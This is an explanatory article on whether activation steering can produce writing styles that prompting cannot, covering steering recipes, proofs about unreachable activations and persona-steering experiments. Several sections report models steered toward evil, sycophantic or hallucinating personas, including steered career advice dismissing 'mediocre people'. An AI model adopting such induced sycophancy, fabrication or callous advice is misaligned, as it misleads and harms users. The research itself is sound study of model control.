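# Activation steering and writing style: can it go beyond prompting?

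## How prompts and steering vectors change a model's style

Activation steering controls what a language model writes by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Prompting, the older and far more common method, uses text such as an instruction, a description or a few writing samples. Either method can make a model's writing more formal, angrier or slightly Shakespearean. Prompting is easier, so steering needs some other advantage to be useful. One that researchers have suggested is that it might produce writing that no prompt can.

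### What counts as style

Style is a text's tone, word choice, syntax, structure and perspective, as distinct from its content. "The shop shuts at six" and "Pray note, good sir, that our doors close at six" carry the same information in two styles.

Researchers who steer models often use the word "style" more loosely. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) covers three kinds: positive or negative sentiment, six basic emotions, and modern or Shakespearean English. Only the last is style in the narrow sense. A positive and a negative review of the same restaurant differ in tone, but they also make different claims about the food. Most of the paper's experiments concern sentiment and emotion, and Konen and colleagues say that writing style needs closer study.

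### From prompt to text

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that served for much of the early steering work, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this model. Each layer computes two things and adds them to the vector: an attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector on its own. In symbols, if h is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves it is

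h + attention(h, earlier tokens) + feed-forward(the result so far).

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream because every layer adds to it. The numbers in it at a given layer are that layer's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay fixed throughout, so the tokens determine every activation. A user can change the activations only by changing the tokens.

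An instruction such as "write the answer in a cheerful manner" affects style through attention. The model computes activations for the instruction's tokens, and its attention steps use those activations each time it computes a new token. A style description works the same way but specifies more, such as short sentences, no adjectives, and second person throughout. With few-shot examples, the user pastes in several samples of the wanted writing, and the model tends to continue the pattern, as it learned to do in training. This helps with styles that are easier to show than to describe.

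*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to phrasing and to the order of examples among the known weaknesses of prompts, so two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can give noticeably different results. Intensity is also hard to control with a prompt. A user can ask for a "negative" answer or an "extremely negative" one, but there is no token for 1.3 times as negative, and it is hard to know in advance how much the two answers will differ.

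### The steering recipe

Steering skips the search for tokens and edits the activations directly. The common recipe has four steps.

1. Collect contrastive texts: one set that shows the wanted style and one that lacks it.
2. Run every text through the model and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average each set and subtract. The result, v = (average with the style) − (average without it), is a steering vector, and this way of making it is the difference of means.
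4. While the model writes, replace the activation h at that layer with h' = h + αv and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The number α is the steering strength. A larger α pushes the model harder towards the style, and a negative α pushes it away. Steering requires no retraining, and setting α to zero restores the original model.

Konen and colleagues used this method on Alpaca-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. For each style, they took the average activation of texts in that style and subtracted the average over the other styles in the same dataset. They steered the model at layers 18 to 20, a little past the middle, where a simple classifier could tell positive from negative reviews almost perfectly from the activations alone. The texts used to compute the averages can come from anywhere, including a single author's collected writing.

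The method also works with far less data. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made vectors from a single contrastive pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". When they added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector in GPT-2-XL, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Subtracting "Hate" mattered, because when they used a blank prompt in its place, the model continued with insults. The subtraction cancels what the two prompts share (both are single words for strong feelings) and leaves what distinguishes them.

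The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector partway through a model's computation produces more than noise. It holds that a model encodes a concept such as sentiment as a direction in the space of its activations. If cheerfulness is a direction, moving along it should make the text more cheerful whatever the subject. Ostermann and colleagues point out that steering can work even if this doesn't hold for every concept and layer, as long as the structure is approximately linear and stable enough for adding a vector to have a predictable effect.

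Papers also differ in which tokens they add the vector to. Turner and colleagues add it only at the first few tokens of the prompt, and attention carries the effect to later tokens. Many later methods add the same vector at the same strength to every token of the response, which *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) calls constant activation steering.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model had activations with only two numbers. The first rises with the formality of the wording and the second with how much the text concerns law. (Real activations have thousands of entries and rarely come with such tidy labels.) Two formal samples, a letter and a contract clause, give the activations (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average to (6, 3). Two casual samples, a message about football and one about a parking fine, give (3, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference:

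v = (6, 3) − (2, 2) = (4, 1).

Now two users ask casual questions. One is about baking bread and has the activation (2, 1). The other is about a rent dispute and has the activation (1, 4). Adding αv at different strengths gives:

| α | Bread question | Rent question | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | 49° |
| 0.5 | (4, 1.5) | (3, 4.5) | 36° |
| 1 | (6, 2) | (5, 5) | 27° |
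| 5 | (22, 6) | (21, 9) | 8° |

At α = 1 the bread question has a formality of 6, the same as the average formal sample, so the answer should be about as formal as those samples. The question has also unintentionally moved one unit towards law, because one of the formal samples was a contract and the vector therefore includes a shift towards law as well as formality.

At α = 5, the activation becomes (22, 6), though no sample text had a formality above 7, and the remaining layers have to process a vector unlike any in training. Models of this kind also rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer uses it, so direction matters more than size. Steering reduces the angle between the bread and rent activations from 49 degrees to 8, because the added part is about nine times as long as the original bread activation. The later layers therefore lose most of the information about which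 question to answer.

Steering a real model can fail because the strength is too high or because the vector carries content as well as style. When Konen and colleagues steered Alpaca-7B too strongly towards sadness and asked for a fictional character, the model described an elderly woman with "a sadly sadly sadly sadly" and kept repeating the word. Their vector for positive sentiment, built from restaurant reviews, also made the model write about food. Asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the steered model described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a dinner with a variety of flavours. The Shakespeare dataset was less prone to this problem because it pairs each line with a modern translation, so the content largely cancels in the subtraction.

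No single value of α is always safe, because its effect depends on the length of v, the layer and the style. Konen and colleagues used 0.8 for modern English and 1.6 for Shakespearean. Turner and colleagues typically used values between 3 and 15, and got broken sentences about weddings at 100. Their anger vector at strength 10 was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, yet the model still wrote fluent, angry prose. Under the two-dimensional picture, the output should have collapsed. One likely reason it didn't is that they changed only the first few token positions. They say they do not understand when large strengths do damage.

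### The hypothesis that steering reaches further

So far, steering seems to give finer control over effects that prompts can also produce. Turner and colleagues hypothesise that it can also elicit a wider range of abilities from a model than prompting can. They give the example of a model trained on texts by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, which steering might make both eloquent and mathematical.

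It might be hard to prompt a model to write mathematics in fine prose, because mathematics in the training texts is always written in clumsy prose. A prompt that elicits mathematics therefore also makes clumsy prose more likely, and one that elicits fine prose makes poetry more likely. The model may have learned both skills and still never use them together, because it saw no text that combined them. An intervention on the activations does not have to correspond to any text, so in principle it could activate both skills at once.

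They did not test whether steering can bring out a combination of abilities that prompts fail to bring out, and they call the idea speculation. Their experiments measure whether steering can change a text's sentiment, toxicity and topic, whether it damages the model's factual knowledge, and how random vectors affect the model.

They did test a narrower worry, that a steering vector only acts as an extra word in the prompt. In one experiment, they took the vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" before any layer had processed them and added the difference at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL. The text became barely angrier, if at all, whereas the vector made from layer-20 activations produced a stream of abuse, so the layers in between evidently contribute much of the effect. In another experiment, they compared a "weddings" vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, and measured perplexity,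 which is lower the better a model predicts a text. Both methods improved prediction of sentences about weddings by similar amounts, reducing perplexity to 0.875 of the original with the vector and 0.890 with the word. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged, at 0.994 of the original, while the extra word raised it to 1.132.

This is decent evidence that the vector is not equivalent to that extra word, but weak evidence about prompting in general, because someone who wanted a model to write about weddings would ask for that instead of putting one noun before every sentence.

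The same objection applies to the example of the poets and mathematicians. A modern instruction-following model may well produce a proof in graceful prose when asked, because it has been trained extensively to combine requests, as GPT-2-XL was not. The example is most convincing for models that can only imitate whole types of author, which are now mostly of historical interest.

Steering has a problem in this example too, because every eloquent text in the imagined library is a poem and every awkward one is mathematics. A difference of means between the two groups would therefore also include the difference between poetry and mathematics. As in the restaurant problem, adding it would change more than intended, pushing the model away from mathematics as well as clumsiness. A clean eloquence vector would require pairs of texts that differ only in eloquence, and the training texts in the example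 don't contain any.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect less from steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a model as if it held a degree of belief that a certain concept, such as a persona or a style, applies to the current text. By Bayes' rule,

log(odds of the concept) = log(odds before any examples) + log(strength of the evidence).

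In this account, examples in the prompt add to the evidence, and steering shifts the starting odds. If the starting odds of a style are 1 to 99 and each example triples them, three examples bring the probability to 21%, four to 45% and five to 71%, following an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle. A vector that multiplies the starting odds by nine then has the same effect as two examples. In the paper's experiments, a mathematical model of this form predicted behaviour well under both interventions, in settings borrowed from earlier work on prompts with many examples. If writing style behaves the same way, a vector for a style the model already has would let the user reach the same result with fewer examples. The account is less informative about the more interesting case of a vector that points towards no concept the model has learned.

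Konen and colleagues write that steering has the potential to generate new styles beyond what pretraining provides. This is a conjecture, but their experiments steer towards sentiments, emotions and Shakespeare's style, all of which people routinely ask for in prompts.

### Three meanings of "beyond prompting"

Part of the difficulty is that "beyond prompting" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another. It is worth keeping three apart:

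- (a) an internal state that no prompt produces;
- (b) a style, held across many inputs, that no prompt produces;
- (c) a style that prompts could produce, but in practice produce less strongly, less finely or at greater cost.

Meaning (a) concerns only activations. It can be proved mathematically, because the set of possible prompts is countable while steering can move an activation by any amount. But a new activation doesn't necessarily change the writing. Many different activations lead to the same next token, so a vector that shifts every activation very slightly could leave the output unchanged.

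Most people mean (b) when they ask whether steering can do something new. The definition includes "held across many inputs" because a prompt can trivially produce any single text by including it and asking the model to copy it. A style carries over to new subjects, so the comparison has to be between a steered model and one reusable prompt across many tasks. Even then, (b) is hard to establish, because an experimenter can try a hundred prompts that all fall short and might still miss one that works. The evidence for (b) is stronger when the prompts that fail are better, so a one-line instruction is a poor test.

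Meaning (c) is easier to measure and matters more to someone with a practical task. Some of steering's advantages here follow from how it works. Turner and colleagues note that a vector takes up no room in the context window, the limited span of text a model can process at once, and that its strength can be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps. But someone has to search for a good layer and strength, and they need access to the activations, which outside users of most commercial models don't have.

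Whether steering produces a style more strongly than a prompt depends a lot on the style. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that steering matches or beats prompting for personality traits but falls well behind for public figures and stock characters such as pirates, where the model has to supply specific knowledge or vocabulary. Similarly, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that steering can match prompting when the target is broad but falls behind as the target becomes more specific. Both results suggest that a single vector may not be enough to produce an intricate style.

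An advantage of type (c) can also disappear when the model changes. Kurzeja and a co-author trained steering vectors to make Google's Gemini 1.5 models more truthful. On the first version, the vectors raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than ten percentage points. On the second version, prompting had improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and the project ended. Truthfulness is not a style, but the same thing could happen in a comparison of styles.

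## Proofs about internal states that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state, or activation, that no text prompt can produce in the unsteered model. "Almost surely" means that exceptions can exist but have probability zero. The proof extends an earlier theorem about ordinary prompts.

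### Distinct prompts give distinct activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last tokens. This is surprising because several parts of a model discard information. For example, rescaling a vector to a standard length erases its original length.

To follow the proof, fix two different prompts, s and s′, and let θ stand for the model's weights. Define

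h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

where r(s; θ) is the activation at the last token of s. The function h is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. Every operation in the model is smooth in a strong sense that mathematicians call real-analytic, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as the shoreline of an island has length but no area.

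One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything except the vectors that represent tokens and positions. If they differ earlier, one attention step can copy the first mismatch forward. The random initial weights have zero probability of landing in a set without volume, and the paper shows that gradient descent never moves them into one in a finite number of steps. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors.

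The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts, drawn from 100,000 texts, and found no collision in any model or layer. They set the collision threshold at a distance of one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

The paper also presents SipIt, an algorithm based on the theorem that recovers a prompt from its activations. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SipIt can work through the prompt one token at a time. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves on to the second position. SipIt recovered every token of 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small.

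### Why a steered activation matches no prompt

Prompts are countable, meaning we could list them one by one, starting with the shortest. If we treat activations as vectors of real numbers, they form a continuum, which is too large to list this way.

Suppose a model's activation were a single number and the model accepted only three prompts, with activations 1, 4 and 9. Adding v to one of these gives another only if v is one of the six differences between them (3, 5, 8 and their negatives). A v drawn at random from a continuous range misses all six with probability one. A million prompts would have about a trillion differences, but a random v would still miss them all with probability one, because even an infinite list of single values has zero total length.

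Mishra and colleagues prove this for real models in three cases.

**Random vectors.** Draw both the weights and the vector v at random, and replace h with

g(θ, v) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²,

where r′ is an activation from any candidate prompt and r + v is the steered one. Setting v to zero turns g back into h, which is not zero everywhere, so g is not either. The same reasoning then gives a collision a probability of zero. There are only countably many candidate prompts, and countably many zero probabilities still add up to zero.

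**Difference-of-means vectors.** In practice, people compute v from the model's own activations, so it is not independent of them and might exactly match a difference between two prompts. This happens when each contrast set contains a single text. If v is the activation of "Love" minus the activation of "Hate", adding v at strength 1 to the activation of "Hate" gives the activation of "Love", which a prompt can produce. The theorem therefore requires at least two texts in each set. Since v is then an average of real-analytic functions of the weights, the same proof works, but it needs a new choice of weights to show that g is not always zero.

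The proof also assumes that, within each contrast set, no position holds the same token in every text. Mishra and colleagues say this is true of all practical contrast sets, but it isn't true of ordinary chat data, where every prompt opens with the same marker and usually ends with the same markers too. The proof looks repairable. Where it relies on final tokens, it fails only if every text in one set ends in the same token and every text in the other set ends in a different one, which a shared chat format prevents.

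Someone could also choose v adversarially, so that one steered token's activation matches the one a prompt produces. But constant steering adds the same v at the next token, where a match would require a different vector. For example, if the unsteered activations are 1 and then 4, and the target prompt produces 3 and then 9, v = 2 matches the first activation, but matching the second would take v = 5. Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations almost surely stop matching at the next token.

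This last result depends on the vector being constant. An intervention that added a different vector at every token could copy a prompt's activations exactly. *Steer Like the LLM* varies only the strength from token to token, so that steering behaves more like a prompt.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts by running SipIt on steered activations. One test used a persona vector, which is a difference of means for a character trait, here "evil". They added it at the middle layer of three small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B). The ten prompts were open questions, such as how someone could get ahead quickly in their career. Without steering, Llama's advice was to have clear goals and a strong network. With steering, its advice was not to waste time on mediocre people. The vector evidently changes the advice as well as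 the tone, so the test concerns personality more than style in the narrow sense.

The search recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations on all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced a close enough match. The researchers then took the nearest token at each position. In most cases, these tokens spelled out the original question, and the model answered it as it would without steering. In Llama, raising the steering strength did not bring the activations closer to any other tokens.

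This search is complete for the first position of any prompt, because the first token's activation depends on nothing before it and the search tries the whole vocabulary. For the same reason, the result is fairly easy to get. Chat prompts normally begin with a fixed marker, and the failure to find a match may only mean that adding a vector to this marker's activation doesn't give the activation of any other single token.

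The search also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. People who want a certain style usually put an instruction or examples before their question, which moves the question to later positions and changes its activations through attention. When Mishra and colleagues put many examples of steered behaviour before a question, Llama began to behave similarly, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They acknowledge that some other prompt might still match.

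### What the theorem implies for style

A new internal state is much easier to produce than a new style. "Answer cheerfully" and "Give a cheerful answer" are different prompts, so by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues they almost surely produce different activations, but the writing should be much the same. Any prompt that nobody has typed before puts the model into a new state, and the writing that follows is usually ordinary.

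The theorem also only rules out exact matches, so it applies even to steering vectors too small to affect the text. Countability alone doesn't imply large gaps. For example, the fractions are countable, but there is a fraction as close as you like to π. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so there must be gaps between their activations, but the gaps could be too small to matter. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can get to a steered activation.

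Some different prompts produce almost identical activations. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that, under certain conditions, repeating the last token of a long enough sequence changes the final activation by an arbitrarily small amount. In Gemma 7B, the activations for a string of about 50 ones and a string with one more were already nearly indistinguishable at hardware precision. The model then gives both strings the same answer, even though their activations differ in exact arithmetic.

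Steered activations may also lie close to those a prompt can produce, even if no prompt matches them exactly. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) finds that an instruction mostly shifts the activations of the text after it by a common vector, which is roughly what steering does.

Even if steering produced a paragraph in an entirely new style, this would do little to prove that steering can go beyond prompting, because a prompt can ask the unsteered model to copy the paragraph. Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test, telling Llama-3.2-1B to copy out a steered answer. The model reproduced the answer word for word, so a reader would have seen no difference, but its activations at those words still differed from the steered ones, as the theorem predicts.

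Prompts can also control individual words without containing the answer. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) describes a search for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen next token. Across 5,000 Wikipedia passages, ten or fewer added tokens were enough to elicit the true next token more than 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens with the highest probability under the model, the figure was over 85%. Each prompt was tailored to one passage and one token, so the results reveal little about whether prompts can produce a consistent style.

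A prompt that asks the model to repeat a given text can't reproduce a style across many inputs, because it would have to contain the answer to every future question. The theorem doesn't establish whether some other prompt could, because it compares only activations, not the resulting texts.

Other theoretical work finds limits on what prompts can make a model do. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that hard prompts, which consist of real tokens, cannot make a fixed model solve every task to a given accuracy if prompt length is limited to polynomial growth. *GenCtrl* (2026) applies control theory, in which a system is controllable over a set of outputs if it can be brought from any starting point to any output in the set. It finds that current models are seldom controllable in this sense, even on simple tasks.

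These limits concern behaviour, so they are more relevant to style. But a constant vector cannot make a model solve every task either. The limits would favour steering only if a vector could produce some style that no prompt could, and neither paper identifies such a style.

### The count in finite precision

The proofs treat activations as real numbers, but computers usually store each entry of an activation in 16 bits. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) points out that activations are no longer guaranteed to be distinct after coarse rounding. Mishra and colleagues say the same of their own theorem, although a version of Llama with 4-bit weights gave similar results in their experiments.

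A simple count shows how much changes. Llama-3.1-8B has activations with 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At 16 bits per entry:

- The number of possible activations at one position is 2^(16 × 4,096) = 2^65,536, or about 10^19,728.
- The number of prompts with N tokens is 128,000^N, or about 10^(5.107 × N).

The number of possible prompts equals the number of possible activations when N is about 19,728 / 5.107, or roughly 3,900 tokens. This is a few thousand words of English, and many models accept much longer prompts. Beyond this length, there are more prompts than activations, so some prompts must produce the same activation. Counting alone then no longer guarantees that steering can reach an activation that no prompt produces.

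Prompts may still miss most of the possible activations, because the activations they produce aren't spread out evenly. Von Strauss took prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts and rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits per entry, which leaves about 10^4,932 possible activations. If the prompts' activations were scattered at random, it would be practically impossible for even two prompts to share the same rounded activation, but 1,713 pairs did. At 8 bits, there were no such pairs. The rounding exaggerates the crowding somewhat, because a few very large entries can set the scale and push many smaller ones to the same value. Still, the prompts' activations evidently occupy a small part of the available space, and steering may well be able to reach activations outside it.

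To fully reproduce a steered state over a whole reply, a prompt has to match the activations at every token. A context window of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^654,000 possible prompts. A reply of n tokens has 10^(19,728 × n) possible activation sequences, which is the larger number once n reaches 34. So for a reply of two or three sentences, some activation sequences match no prompt, even in 16-bit arithmetic. This count doesn't show that a particular steering vector produces one of those sequences.

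Finite precision also limits steering. A single vector stored in the same format has at most 10^19,728 possible values, so it can select among no more behaviours than a prompt of about 3,900 tokens can.

### Steering and examples as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues give a nearly opposite account in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In it, steering and examples both change the odds that a concept applies. The full formula is

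log(odds of the concept) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The other four numbers come from fitting the formula to a model's behaviour: b is the log odds without steering or examples, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ is the weight of the examples, and α determines how quickly additional examples lose value.

The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and a linear classifier can read off the log odds of each concept, then adding m times a concept's direction raises its log odds by an amount proportional to m. This shift doesn't depend on the input, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the starting odds. If each example carried equal weight, the examples' contribution would grow in proportion to N. Earlier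 experiments with long prompts found diminishing returns, which the exponent 1 − α allows for.

With some invented values, the trade-off is easy to see. Let a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With no steering and no examples, the log odds are −4, a probability of just under 2%. The odds become even when

2m − 4 + √N = 0, or N = (4 − 2m)².

| Steering strength m | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|
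| −1 | 36 |
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1 |

Steering at strength 1 reduces the number of examples needed from 16 to 4, and steering away from the concept raises it to 36.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model answered yes or no to whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The prompts contained up to 128 answered examples, and the steering vectors were differences of means applied at layer 12. After fitting the four numbers for each persona, the researchers predicted the probabilities of the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. These predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the model adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

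The results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and in Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The formula also worked when the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96). It was somewhat less accurate for traits that models readily endorse, such as an interest in science (0.87).

This is good evidence that the effects of steering and examples add up predictably, but much weaker evidence that steering can do nothing more than examples can. When a test allows only yes or no, the outcome is a single probability, and any two methods that can move it from near zero to near one will look interchangeable. A page of prose involves hundreds of choices of word and sentence structure, and a steered model could differ from a prompted one in any of them without affecting a yes-or-no test. The formula also describes averages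 over 100 random sets of examples, so we can learn little from it about any individual prompt.

The account fails at high steering strengths. Llama's answers matched the formula at strengths between about −3 and 3 for some personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Beyond that range, the formula predicts near certainty, but the model's answers drifted towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples of the persona. Strong steering therefore has an effect that examples don't, but in this test it only made the answers random.

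Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest several explanations, one of which is that the model may not represent the concept, in which case no amount of steering would change its belief. If that is right, steering can strengthen a style only if the model already represents it.

Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but argue that steering and examples are different mechanisms, because there need not be any set of examples that reproduces a steered model's activations. Their experiment supports this, because examples changed the behaviour but moved the activations further away.

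The two positions are compatible. In the belief model, the odds of a concept depend on a single number, how far the activation extends along the concept's direction. An activation with 4,096 entries has 4,095 other independent directions, so a steered activation and a prompted one can express the same degree of belief and still be far apart. If those other differences don't affect the later layers, steering only produces a style that prompts can already produce. If they do affect word choice or sentence rhythm, the steered text could have qualities that the prompted text lacks, and a test that records only "yes" or "no" would not detect them.

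## Measurements of what a prompt does inside the model

Mishra and colleagues proved that a prompt almost surely can't reproduce a steered state, but their theorem leaves open whether a vector can reproduce what a prompt does. If it can, the two methods may be close in practice, even though their activations never match exactly. *Steer Like the LLM*, by Heyman and Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs, addresses this question by measuring how an instruction changes a model's activations and training a simple form of steering to copy the change.

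### A prompt as a set of interventions

Suppose a model answers a question with "agree with everything the user says" in its prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte keep the answer and run the model over it again, this time with the question but without the instruction. The answer's tokens are the same in both runs, so any difference in their activations comes from the instruction. For token i of the answer, the prompt's intervention is

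Δᵢ = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it).

Adding Δᵢ to each unprompted activation gives exactly the prompted one, so prompting is a kind of activation steering. Similarly, *Learning without training* (2025) shows that running part of a model with a context gives the same output as running it without the context after a small change to the feed-forward weights.

A prompt's effect is still complicated, despite these two results. Each token has its own Δᵢ, which depends on the instruction, the question and everything written so far. The only way to get every Δᵢ is to run the prompt. A steering vector is useful because researchers can compute it once and apply it to new questions.

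Constant steering would copy a prompt perfectly if every Δᵢ had the same direction and length, but the lengths are very different.

### How the effect varies between tokens

When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the instruction changed the layer 16 activations a lot at some tokens and barely at others. They saw the same with other traits and models. The largest changes were at sentence boundaries and at what they call branching points, where the answer could go towards or away from the trait. In one test, a user complains that holidays have become too commercial, and the model replies that it wholeheartedly shares the sentiment. An instruction can make a difference just before "wholeheartedly", but it has little effect in the middle of the word, where the model has only one sensible way to continue.

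Constant steering can't reproduce this pattern. If a prompt shifts four tokens along one direction by 9, 1, 1 and 1, the best constant shift is their average, 3. That is a third of the prompt's shift for the first token and three times its shift for the others. Raising the strength brings the first token closer to the prompt's shift but takes the others further from it, which may partly explain why strong steering damages a text.

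The effect is uneven across layers too. In all three models Heyman and Vandeputte examined, layers that contributed a lot alternated with layers that contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. The accumulated effect began to level off around the layer that earlier researchers had found to work best for steering. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, that layer was either the last with a large contribution or the one after it. This makes sense if a vector added at one layer has to supply the whole effect.

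### Copying a prompt through attention

A prompt affects later tokens only through attention, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) works out when steering can imitate that effect. An attention step consists of several heads. Each head takes a weighted average of vectors called values, one from each token it can read. The weight on a token depends on how well its key vector matches the query vector of the token doing the reading.

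To see how the imitation works, let the values be single numbers. A head reads one token with value 1 and weight 4, and the last token of the question, with value 2 and weight 1. A prompt then adds a token with value 6 and weight 3. The head's output becomes

(4×1 + 1×2 + 3×6) / (4 + 1 + 3) = 3.

Steering can produce the same output without the extra token if it edits the question's last token to contribute as much as the two tokens did together. The edited token needs their combined weight, 1 + 3 = 4, and their weighted average value, (1×2 + 3×6) / 4 = 5. The output is then (4×1 + 4×5) / 8 = 3 again. Zhu and Zhu prove that a vector with this effect exists as long as some direction changes how much attention the token receives without changing its value.

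The match is exact for one reading token, but another token has a different query and so different weights. If it gave the question's last token a weight of 2 and the prompt token a weight of 1, the combined value should be about 3.3, but the vector would still set it to 5. Zhu and Zhu show that the same vector keeps working only for queries that differ in certain directions, and that the error for other queries grows at most in proportion to their distance from this set. A single prompt token rules out one or two directions, and each further token can rule out more, so longer prompts are harder to copy. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the errors tended to rise with prompt length. If this carries over to whole models, a page of writing samples should be much harder to replace with one vector than the instruction "be formal". But the proof covers a single layer and holds the surrounding activations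 fixed, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that it makes prompting and steering equivalent for a whole response.

They also tested how few tokens need steering by adding a vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. Across four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability. Prompting performed well on sentiment and politeness, the two tasks closest to style. Steering was stronger at making models refuse harmful requests and at making them write a final answer in plain text when they tended to put it in a box. The effect of brief steering could last because the first steered words become context for the rest, or because steering changes some lasting internal state. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

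### The replacement model

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the assumption that a prompt pushes along one direction but let the strength vary between tokens. Their Prompt Steering Replacement changes an activation h to

h' = h + α·λ(h)·z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

Here z is the direction, α is the overall strength, and λ(h) is the strength for this token. A small probe computes λ from the token's activation, using a list of weights w and a number b. The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, turns negative results into zero, so some tokens can go unsteered. With w = (2, −1) and b = −3, for example, λ is 6 for the activation (5, 1) and 0 for (1, 2).

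A token's activation can reveal how strongly an absent prompt would have affected that token. The attention weight on a prompt token comes from multiplying the prompt token's key by a query, which the model computes from the reading token's own activation. The probe's weights can take the place of the key.

The training data came from an automated pipeline for persona traits. For each trait it supplied 20 questions and five instructions that elicit the trait, and the model answered every combination ten times, which makes 1,000 answers. Heyman and Vandeputte threw out answers that were incoherent or did not show the trait. They then fitted w, b and z in one of two ways:

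- **Mean squared error** brings the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones, in the steered layer and in those after it.
- **Likelihood** makes the prompted answers as probable as possible under steering, whatever happens to the activations.

One version steers at a single layer, and another steers at every layer, with a separate direction and probe for each.

Steering strength can vary by token without imitating a prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how far each activation already extends along a trait's direction. It pushes those below a threshold in proportion to the shortfall and leaves the rest alone, since they already show the trait. However, the tokens with the largest shortfall are not necessarily the ones a prompt would change most.

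### Persona results at equal coherence

The main test used three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make things up). One LLM judge scored trait expression and another scored coherence, both from 0 to 100. Almost any steering method can express a trait more strongly if the text is allowed to become incoherent, so Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its coherence matched that of prompting. The table gives trait expression at that strength, averaged over the three traits. All the trained methods in the table use mean squared error.

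| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Replacement, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The all-layer replacement beat prompting on every model, by about one point on the two Llamas and by 12 points on Qwen. It also beat prompting on AxBench, a broader benchmark of steering methods.

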